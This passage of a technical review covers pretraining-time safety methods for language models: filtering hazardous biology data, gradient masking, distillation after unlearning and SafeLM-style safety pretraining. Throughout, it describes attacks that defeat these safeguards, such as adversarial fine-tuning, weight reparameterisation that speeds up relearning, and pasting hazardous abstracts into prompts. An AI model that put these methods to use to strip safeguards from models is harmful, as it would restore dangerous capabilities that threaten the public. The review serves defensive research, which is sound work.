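and its slope at a = 0 is −1. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, moves the weight against the slope. One step of size 1 takes a from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time. It had no information about the answer at release and needed only one step to learn it, because the input already contained what it needed. Something similar could happen in a filtered language model if its general biology makes the missing facts easy to learn.

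The group fine-tuned the unfiltered and strong-filter models from *Deep Ignorance* on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with three random seeds, and measured accuracy on both the training questions and held-out ones. It then changed the strong-filter model's weights without changing its outputs, which takes no extra data or training, and repeated the fine-tuning. Finally, it made a similar change to the unfiltered model, this time to slow its learning.

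| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, weights changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, weights changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model's disadvantage vanished on the training questions and shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0 on the held-out questions. The slowed-down unfiltered model did even worse on the held-out questions than the filtered model as released.

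Rosati and colleagues write that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but their numbers support a weaker conclusion. The filtered model was still behind on held-out accuracy, which is the better measure of knowledge because a model can memorize its training questions. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, since there were only three seeds and standard deviations of up to five points. The main comparison also puts a sped-up filtered model against an unfiltered one that nobody had tried to speed up. An attacker would choose the fastest version of either model, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, and say that filtering can still be useful.

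The result is still a serious problem for the claim that filtered models resist fine-tuning, because changing the starting point took little compute and recovered more than half of the held-out gap in 293 steps. The experiment doesn't overturn the WikiText result, since rearranging the weights can't explain how a filtered model would know biology it had never encountered. It does show that a model can lack knowledge at release and still learn it faster than the first tests suggested.

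### Hazardous text in the prompt

Someone who wants a filtered model to work with dangerous biology may not need to train it, because they can paste the relevant text into the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered every question once under each condition.

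The filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. The small remaining gap may be because some background knowledge still helps.

Circuit breaking complements filtering because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to give the right answer even when it was in the prompt. They also resisted attacks that used worked examples or altered activations better than models with only one defence. Adding circuit breaking improved resistance to fine-tuning slightly at best.

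None of the defences, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking, withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts. Fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking, and the abstracts supplied the facts that filtering had kept out. This attack is realistic for an open-weight model because anyone who can download the weights can do both steps.

The team defends filtering by arguing that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for questions that a single abstract answers. It is weaker if the model can combine many papers, explain them to a beginner or work out why an experiment failed, and this test measured none of those abilities.

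The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could filter its model and then give only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers, which the model could use to help them. The developer of an open-weight model can't control who gives the model which documents.

### Going further than filtering

Training a model on false facts might make it even harder to teach than leaving facts out would. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways, then mixed the results into midtraining. One version replaced names and numbers with plausible errors that a layperson wouldn't notice. The other kept the subject of each paragraph but filled it with irrelevant school biology, so that a passage about anthrax would contain material on mitochondria and chloroplasts.

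The false documents slightly slowed the return of multiple-choice performance during fine-tuning, but they gave no benefit on the other tests, where they were more likely to raise scores than lower them. The team suspects that training on so much text about biology, even when it was wrong, made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent false account for a model to learn. A more careful design might do better, since Anthropic researchers had earlier reported success in changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents. But this experiment gives developers no reason to fill training data with misinformation.

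A more direct approach has had better results, though on much smaller models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of about 0.1 to 1 billion parameters from scratch, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine until they had cut 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which lowered the probability the model assigned to medical text.

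Each model was fine-tuned on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. Its resistance was the number of tokens it needed before it could predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model could at release. For the largest models, this was about 100,000 tokens with filtering alone, roughly the length of a novel, and 2.09 million with filtering and gradient ascent, about 20 times as many. The ratio was about three for the smallest model and grew with model size. Adding gradient ascent barely affected performance on general text, but it hurt performance on biology questions, which overlap with medicine, more than filtering alone did.

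The result for filtering alone seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. A novel's worth of text undid the filter in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while 305 million tokens did not in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes much less text than learning enough facts to pass an exam. Glarou and Jaggi also used smaller models and a much broader subject. Still, given their result, 305 million tokens shouldn't be taken as the amount of fine-tuning that data filtering can generally withstand. Filtering alone also withstood slightly fewer tokens in their largest model than in their smallest (about 100,000 against 130,000), even though the largest had trained on roughly nine times as much text. Even the improved method was undone by less than 1% of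 the tokens that O'Brien's team used.

### How far the results reach

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was weak for its size. Other open models of similar or smaller size did much better on the original WMDP biology test. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their model passed 50% on that test so that they could spend the rest of their computing budget on more filtering experiments. As a result, the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would have in a good modern model.

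| Model | All questions | Multiple choice without shortcuts | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Most of that gap probably comes from longer training on more text. A filter that misses a small share of threat-related documents will let through more of them as the training data grows. A more capable model may also need fewer examples to learn a fact, or may infer some facts from the general biology that remains. *Deep Ignorance* covers only one model size, so it can't show whether filtering helps less as models improve.

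The evidence also covers only one subject. Biology may suit filtering unusually well because so much of its specialist knowledge is in papers full of distinctive terms. The same team found little benefit when it tested models from another group, whose filter targeted toxic and harmful text to stop models complying with harmful requests. The web text and the classifier's training data were also in English, and the team noticed that translation exercises may have caused false alarms. A developer who trains on dozens of languages would need a filter that works in all of them.

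Multiple-choice questions are also a narrow test. They measure whether a model can recognize a fact, but the team acknowledges that real help with a biological weapon might also depend on interpreting images or using tools over many steps. A filtered model could do badly on WMDP and still be useful for planning or troubleshooting. Fine-tuning could also restore some of its correct answers without making it much more helpful in a laboratory.

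The broad filter also removes useful medical text, a loss that general tests mostly miss. The removed documents included an abstract on the causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. A hospital or university that wanted an open model for medical research would probably have to train this material back in by fine-tuning a filtered model on biomedical papers, which is also how the team simulated an attack. The team expects better classifiers to keep far more harmless text, and the large number of false alarms suggests plenty of room for improvement.

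## Other experiments in keeping knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested one kind of filter, on one subject, in models of one size (6.9 billion parameters). Other teams have since tried different methods, subjects and sizes, and most also measured how fast fine-tuning brings the missing knowledge back. The largest model in those relearning tests had five billion parameters. Many of the tests used a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as medicine or the Korean language, because small models know too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference.

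### Anthropic's weapons filter

The experiment most similar to the biology one came out in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They used a small language model to score every document for harmfulness and dropped those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, using the same number of examples for each.

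The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team calls this a 33% reduction because it removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. Tests of code, prose, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology showed no significant drop. But the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing on WMDP, so this is weak evidence about what the filter would do to a strong model.

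The experiment also shows how hard it is to tell whether a classifier works. The team had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules did best of the six classifiers tested on these documents. But when the team added a classifier of this kind as a second stage on real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

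Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning the filtered models to future work, so their result covers safety at release but not whether that safety persists after fine-tuning.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how often this is a problem when trying to remove medicine but keep the neighbouring subject of biology. Only about 23% of their web documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that a classifier flagged as medical, only about half the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore leaves in a lot of medicine and removes a lot of harmless text. Models can learn a surprising amount from scattered fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from French sentences quoted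 on English web pages.

The pair labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in a Google model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already marked as medical. The second rule extends the label from words like "catheter" to whole phrases like "insert the catheter". Labelling all the pretraining data this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of the labels.

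They then tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. Removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the original token.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted the text of medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

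Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on other subjects. Rathi and Radford also varied the strictness of both kinds of filter on models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than the other kind did.

The relearning test consisted of fine-tuning the filtered model on PubMed papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one. For comparison, the test also covered RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a post-training method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

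That last figure is surprisingly low, given how well document filtering held up in *Deep Ignorance*. But the test, like Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, measured text prediction, which probably comes back sooner than factual knowledge. The gap between document filtering and token removal suggests that a thorough filter is much harder to undo than one that lets some material through, but it comes from a single test.

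When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, since a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. But in the models Rathi and Radford trained, stricter filters also lowered performance on everything else. Rough labels harmed token classifiers less than document classifiers, and token classifiers worked nearly as well when their training labels marked only whole sentences or documents.

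Filtering that began 40% of the way through pretraining gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of filtering from the start, which suggests that filtering only the midtraining data to save money would be much less effective.

The model with token removal could still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So a developer who filters tokens can still add refusals afterward, though these may offer little protection once the weights are public.

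### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

When a filter misses a document, that document can affect all of the model's weights. Another approach lets the model train on the unwanted text but controls which weights store the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach and tested it on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. During training, the researchers directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens into a small group of units in eight layers, then deleted those units. Even after retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was 0.182 higher than before on text about biological threats, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

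Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they went through these steps:

1. Before training, reserve a small part of each layer for biology. In this case it was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
2. Run each document labelled as biology through the whole model, but let it change only the reserved weights.
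3. On a sample of documents labelled as something else, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. Train on all remaining documents in the ordinary way, changing any weight.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

If θ_F stands for the reserved weights and θ_R for the rest, the second step replaces the gradient (∇θ_F, ∇θ_R), which says how to change each weight, with

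(∇θ_F, 0)

and the last step sets θ_F = 0. What remains should resemble a model that never trained on biology.

The model had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7% of its training tokens. The team compared it with models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The team then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. In the table, a figure of 38% means the model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 38% less computation. A negative figure means it did better than the unfiltered model.

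| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Cost to medicine, chemistry and environment | Cost to general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 325 | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 38% | 5% |

Fine-tuning undid RMU after 50 steps. Gradient masking was about as hard to undo as filtering, but it kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because the training time freed by filtering went to other articles. Shilov and colleagues also compared their gradient-masked model with filtered models of equal general ability. It relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered model at first, but the difference later disappeared, so some of the knowledge had probably been hidden rather than removed.

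The main advantage of gradient masking is that it tolerates mislabelled documents. Shilov's team trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and withheld the label from 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the weights reserved for Spanish were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. Gradient masking works here because the reserved weights have already begun to specialise in Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too.

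The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny, and Spanish is far easier to tell from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary virology. The missing labels were also random, whereas a real classifier will tend to miss particular kinds of document.

In a larger test in July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a separate module of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. Both methods held up well against malicious fine-tuning, while MaxEnt, a post-training method that makes a model as unsure as possible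 about unwanted text, lost nearly all of its effect. When half the data had no labels, deleting modules removed more knowledge than filtering did.

Roland and colleagues designed the modules for companies that want to give a vetted laboratory access to virology knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. A developer of open-weight models could also use them, but would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing, since anyone with the complete weights has that knowledge. The public would then get something close to a filtered model, and the developer would keep the full version from the same training run. In its plain-language account, Anthropic cautions that the tests measured only how well the models predict text, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

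### Distilling a model that has unlearned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can retain knowledge its outputs no longer reveal. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, including on Korean text, until the two were almost indistinguishable and the bilingual model had no apparent Korean ability. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

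This agrees with Rosati and colleagues' argument that a model's outputs don't show how fast it will relearn. It also suggests a remedy, which is to train a new model to copy the old one's outputs. The developer first trains a model normally, then applies an unlearning method such as MaxEnt to suppress the unwanted knowledge. A new model with random weights then learns to reproduce the suppressed model's next-token probabilities on pretraining text, a process called distillation. The new model learns the abilities that are visible in the outputs, but not the knowledge that remains hidden in the old model's weights.

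Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to overwrite. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the model starts again from scratch. A larger α makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive.

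The team removed Korean from a model with 100 million parameters, and multiplication and division from one with 300 million. They attacked each model with 500 steps of fine-tuning at ten different learning rates and used the result from the rate that worked best for the attacker. In the Korean test, 500 steps came to about eight million tokens. At its strongest setting, the damage-and-repair method matched the resistance of a perfectly filtered model while using 60–80% of the computation that retraining would take. Related abilities got somewhat worse. In the arithmetic model, unlearning cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%, and the team stopped the repair once a model had recovered 95% of that lower score.

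Distillation needs labels only for the unlearning step, which used them for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. An unlabelled hazardous page does little harm during distillation, because the new model learns the suppressed model's predictions about the page rather than its actual text. But any failure of the unlearning step carries over to the new model. RMU suppressed arithmetic less cleanly than MaxEnt, and the models distilled from the RMU model relearned arithmetic faster.

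The method has not yet worked well on a realistic model. When the team applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge came back more slowly, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. The balance between resistance and usefulness was no better than with other unlearning methods. The team could damage the model only lightly, at α = 0.25, because at α = 0.6 it did no better than guessing on MMLU. They had 300 million tokens for the repair, or 0.015% of what Google had used to train the model. A developer with the original data and more computing power could do much better, and many developers already distil their small models from larger ones, so adding an unlearning step would take little extra work.

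### What happens as models grow

So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models at release has widened with model size, even though larger models learn more from each example, which could make filtering less effective. Rathi and Radford found this from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland's team did for virology at seven sizes from 50 million to five billion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that learn to predict protein sequences, up to three billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models, without hurting performance on other proteins.

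These comparisons can make filtering look safer than it is. A large filtered model may know much less about the removed subjects than the same model trained without filtering, and still know more than a small unfiltered model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. Someone deciding whether to publish a model should care about what it can do, and how far it falls short of an unfiltered model that nobody will publish is a poor guide to that.

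The relearning results seem to conflict on how model size affects the recovery of filtered knowledge. For the protein models, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computation needed rose with model size. Roland's larger models also regained less virology knowledge, relative to an unfiltered model, than the smaller ones did. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining computation, and in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, larger models needed slightly fewer tokens to undo plain filtering.

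Much of the disagreement comes from the units used to measure an attack. Suppose one model has ten times as many parameters as another and trains on ten times as many tokens, which is roughly the usual practice. Its pretraining then takes about 100 times as much computation. If both models need the same number of tokens to relearn a subject, the attack on the larger one takes ten times as much computation, because each token takes ten times as much to process. As a share of pretraining computation, however, the attack is only a tenth as large. The attacker also needs the same amount of text for either model, and text may be harder to get than computation.

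These results don't rule out filtering becoming less effective at larger sizes. Rathi and Radford themselves raise the possibility that it works better up to some size and then worse, once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through or from documents they look up. Shilov's team points to data-poisoning experiments in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous documents that a filter misses, a larger model will need a more accurate filter to get the same protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this question as unresolved, along with whether models can piece together dangerous abilities from harmless data. Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but expects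 it to stop working as models become more capable.

A proper answer would require testing the same filter on models of many sizes, with realistic labelling errors and a relearning test that measures skills as well as text prediction. O'Brien has said that EleutherAI and another research group, Geodesic Research, wanted to run a scaling study but lacked the computing power. Early in 2026, he hoped they could do it by the end of the year.

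## Pretraining on rewritten and refusal text

Filtering can keep virology out of a model, but almost any model can write a threatening letter, because that takes no specialist knowledge. Developers have to make the model reluctant to write one. The best-known attempt to do this during pretraining is SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that Maini and colleagues released in April 2025. They rewrote most of the harmful text in the training data instead of deleting it, and added many written refusals. SafeLM has the same architecture as SmolLM2, a small open model from Hugging Face. They trained it on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text.

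### How the team made the data

The team first gave web pages a safety score from 0 (suitable for children) to 5. Mild swearing or a mention of alcohol scores 1, personal insults or amateur financial advice 2, and stereotypes or non-graphic sexual content 3. Slurs, extremist beliefs or encouragement of self-harm score 4. Violent threats, instructions for crimes or the exposure of someone's private details score 5. Each page gets the score of its worst passage.

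A version of GPT-4 scored 10,000 examples, and the team trained a small classifier on the results. A second model, Qwen 2.5-7B, scored pages using the written rubric. The team gave each page the higher of its two scores, which lets fewer unsafe pages through but causes more false alarms. Some of the other models the team tried as scorers were far too strict. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because of "potential radiation exposure", and another flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens for "illegal activity".

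Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were. For scores of 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the page in a randomly chosen style, such as a podcast for middle-school students, a textbook chapter or a conversation between friends. The team prompted it to keep all the ideas, explain why the sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence safe even when quoted alone. Early prompts produced bland summaries that left out important details. The team got better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud.

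The team turned pages with a score of 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which the speaker who declines also suggests an alternative where possible. For variety, the team often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. This may matter for a base model, since the person running it can choose any prompt format. The team based the moral-education articles on these dialogues. For example, a dialogue in which someone asks for a colleague's password might become an article about privacy at work.

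The full recipe also adds harmfulness tags to unsafe text and uses SafeBeam, a search procedure that steers the model's output away from those tags.

### What the 8.4% measures

The study's main result is a fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 38.8% to 8.4%. Both figures come from the last of three tests, which followed refusal training and then benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 8.4% figure, given as 8.3% elsewhere in the paper, also depends on SafeBeam. In the abstract of the conference version, Maini and colleagues describe the fall as a result on standard safety benchmarks and don't mention fine-tuning.

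| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and refusal training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the other two because, at that stage, the team gave the models the beginning of a harmful text to complete. The other rows use requests from four standard collections.

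The middle column is the most relevant to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without SafeBeam. In that column, safety pretraining lowered the final ASR by about two fifths, from 38.8% to 23.0%. The mathematics training raised ASR by 37.2 points for the ordinary model and 22.3 points for the safety-pretrained one. This is a real improvement, but Maini and colleagues overstate it when they write of "only a marginal increase". They also say the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, but a rise from 1.6% to 38.8% is about 24-fold.

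The experiment doesn't test fine-tuning the base model directly, without the refusal training, so only the first row has figures for SafeLM without that training.

### Which kinds of text helped

The team trained models on progressively richer data to find out what each kind of text contributed, then measured their ASR after the same mathematics training. None of these figures involves tags or SafeBeam.

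| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe, possibly because a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognize it. Each kind of added text then lowered the rate, and together they more than halved it.

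Moral education brought the smallest of the three gains by Maini and colleagues' own numbers, although they say it brought the largest. Even so, the comparison is weak evidence about which text is best, because the team added everything in a fixed order. Moral education came last, after the refusal dialogues from which its articles derive, so the model may have had less left to learn from it. Adding it first could have produced a much larger gain.

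The team published its base model, *SafeLM-1.7B*, under the account locuslab. The model card gives a checkpoint name that lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education but no tags. If that name is accurate, 20.0% is a better guide than 8.4% to how the published weights behave after refusal training and training on mathematics.

### When to start

Maini's team used the safety data from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, whether starting later would work better. They trained models of the same size for 600 billion tokens, beginning with only the safest pages and adding the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. Even the model that never received them was trained on filtered data, so the study has no comparison model with ordinary unfiltered pretraining.

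| Start of safety measures | Tokens before the start | Tokens after the start | Average on seven ability tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 600 billion | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

With ordinary decoding, in which the program picks at random among the model's most likely next tokens, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest at release. The filtered model was the least safe, as in the earlier study. After instruction tuning and a round of GSM8K, starting near 20% gave the best results, and starting at 0% also did well. The advantage of starting at 60% seems to fade with fine-tuning, so a developer who tested only at release could choose to start too late. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% worked best.

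Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, because safety lessons can then attach to concepts it already has. If the lessons come too early, the model might learn only shallow rules. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

The design also can't separate the timing of the safety text from its quantity. A model that starts receiving it at 20% of pretraining trains on the mixture with safety text for 480 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% does so for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because more safety text didn't consistently produce a safer model. That doesn't follow, since an intermediate amount of safety text could work best even if timing made no difference. A better test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary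 only when they appear. It would also be useful to test stopping the safety text partway through, as all three models that received it kept receiving it until the end of pretraining.

The error bands in the study seem to come from repeatedly sampling answers from one model for each start. They show how much the score varies with sampling, but it might vary more between pretraining runs with the same schedule. A start near 20% is a sensible default based on these results, though they only weakly support choosing it over 0%.

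It is unclear how many facts are saved by rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them, because results on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, conflict. The model that trained on rewritten text from the start answered twice as many questions correctly as the filtered one. But in the original SafeLM study, the filtered model scored slightly higher, at 34.6% compared with 33.3% for the model with all the added text.

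Sam and colleagues did no adversarial fine-tuning. Their results cover accidental loss of safety, and the best schedule against a deliberate attack could be different.

### Passing the safety to other models

Few developers will want to repeat pretraining to get this kind of safety. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues tried to copy it from SafeLM into models that had gone through ordinary pretraining, using distillation with SafeLM as the teacher.

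In the usual form of distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. A safe teacher rarely writes the beginning of a harmful answer, so the student gets little practice in turning back from one. Shang and colleagues had the student write the answers itself. SafeLM then read each answer and supplied its own probabilities for every next token. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum, over all positions l in the answer, of

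Σᵥ pₗ(v) · log( pₗ(v) / qₗ(v) )

where pₗ(v) is the student's probability for token v at that position and qₗ(v) is SafeLM's. The sum is zero when the two agree. It becomes large when the student favours a token that SafeLM considers very unlikely, such as the first word of a list of instructions after a dangerous question. To save computation, the team counted only the student's 16 likeliest tokens at each position. Ordinary training on instructions and refusals ran alongside, with a weight of 0.3 against 0.7 for the distillation, to keep the student useful.

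One test prompt was a request for good tools for harvesting email addresses. After 250 training steps, the student apologized and then described some popular tools anyway. By step 500, it no longer recommended any.

The main student was SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters. Shang's team compared it with a copy that received only ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned both on GSM8K. The team used two other versions to test whether the choice of teacher and the use of the student's own answers mattered. The figures are averages over the same four sets of harmful requests that Maini's team used.

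| Model | ASR before mathematics | ASR after mathematics | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM after safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on the student's answers | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on the teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 |
| SmolLM2, taught by a model with only ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 |

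All four SmolLM2 versions began from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison is well matched. Distillation helped only when the teacher had been through safety pretraining and the student trained on its own answers. When both conditions were met, the attack success rate rose less than half as much as it did after ordinary safety training.

The result gives some support to safety pretraining, because the student evidently gained something from SafeLM that a model with ordinary safety training lacked. But the student acquired much of it after its own pretraining had finished, so a model doesn't need to learn safety from the beginning for that safety to survive a round of fine-tuning on mathematics.

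SafeLM's rise in this test was 0.64 points, compared with 22.3 points for the safety-pretrained model without SafeBeam in the original study. Both groups fine-tuned on GSM8K and used the same request collections and the same kind of judge. One likely reason for the gap is decoding. Shang's group always took the most likely next token, whereas Sam and colleagues, who say they followed the original setup, sampled from the ten most likely. The fine-tuning settings may also have differed. The ordinary models did much better in Shang's test than in Maini's (14.16% against 38.8%), which suggests that Shang's test was milder. Safety pretraining did better than ordinary safety training in both studies, but the remaining problem looks much smaller in Shang's.

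The transfer was weaker for larger students from another family, Meta's Llama models. Llama splits text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the team first had to group tokens that covered the same stretch of text. Distillation cut the rise in ASR from 18.19 points to 9.87 for a student with three billion parameters, and from 16.19 to 11.42 for one with eight billion. On one of the four request collections, the larger student ended up less safe than the version with ordinary safety training (18% against 15%). When the team matched tokens by position alone, the smaller Llama model ended up worse off than with ordinary safety training.

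Shang and colleagues also tested whether the method could pass on a teacher's lack of hazardous knowledge. They used a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher and Zephyr-7B, an ordinary open model, as the student. After distillation, Zephyr's accuracy on a strict version of the WMDP biology questions was 31.3%, and fine-tuning on mathematics raised it only to 32.0%. The unlearning method RMU removed more of the knowledge at first, leaving accuracy at 28.1%, but the same fine-tuning raised it to 36.3%. Mathematics problems contain no virology, so these results are little evidence of how the distilled model would hold up against an attacker who has biology papers.

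### SafeLM's weakness on ordinary tasks

Maini and colleagues report "no performance degradation on general tasks", but Shang's group found that SafeLM averaged 27.42% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48.00% for SmolLM2 after the same safety training. SafeLM got 26.56% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and 21.13% on a test of common sense, where guessing would give 20%. It solved 5.31% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 31.77% for SmolLM2.

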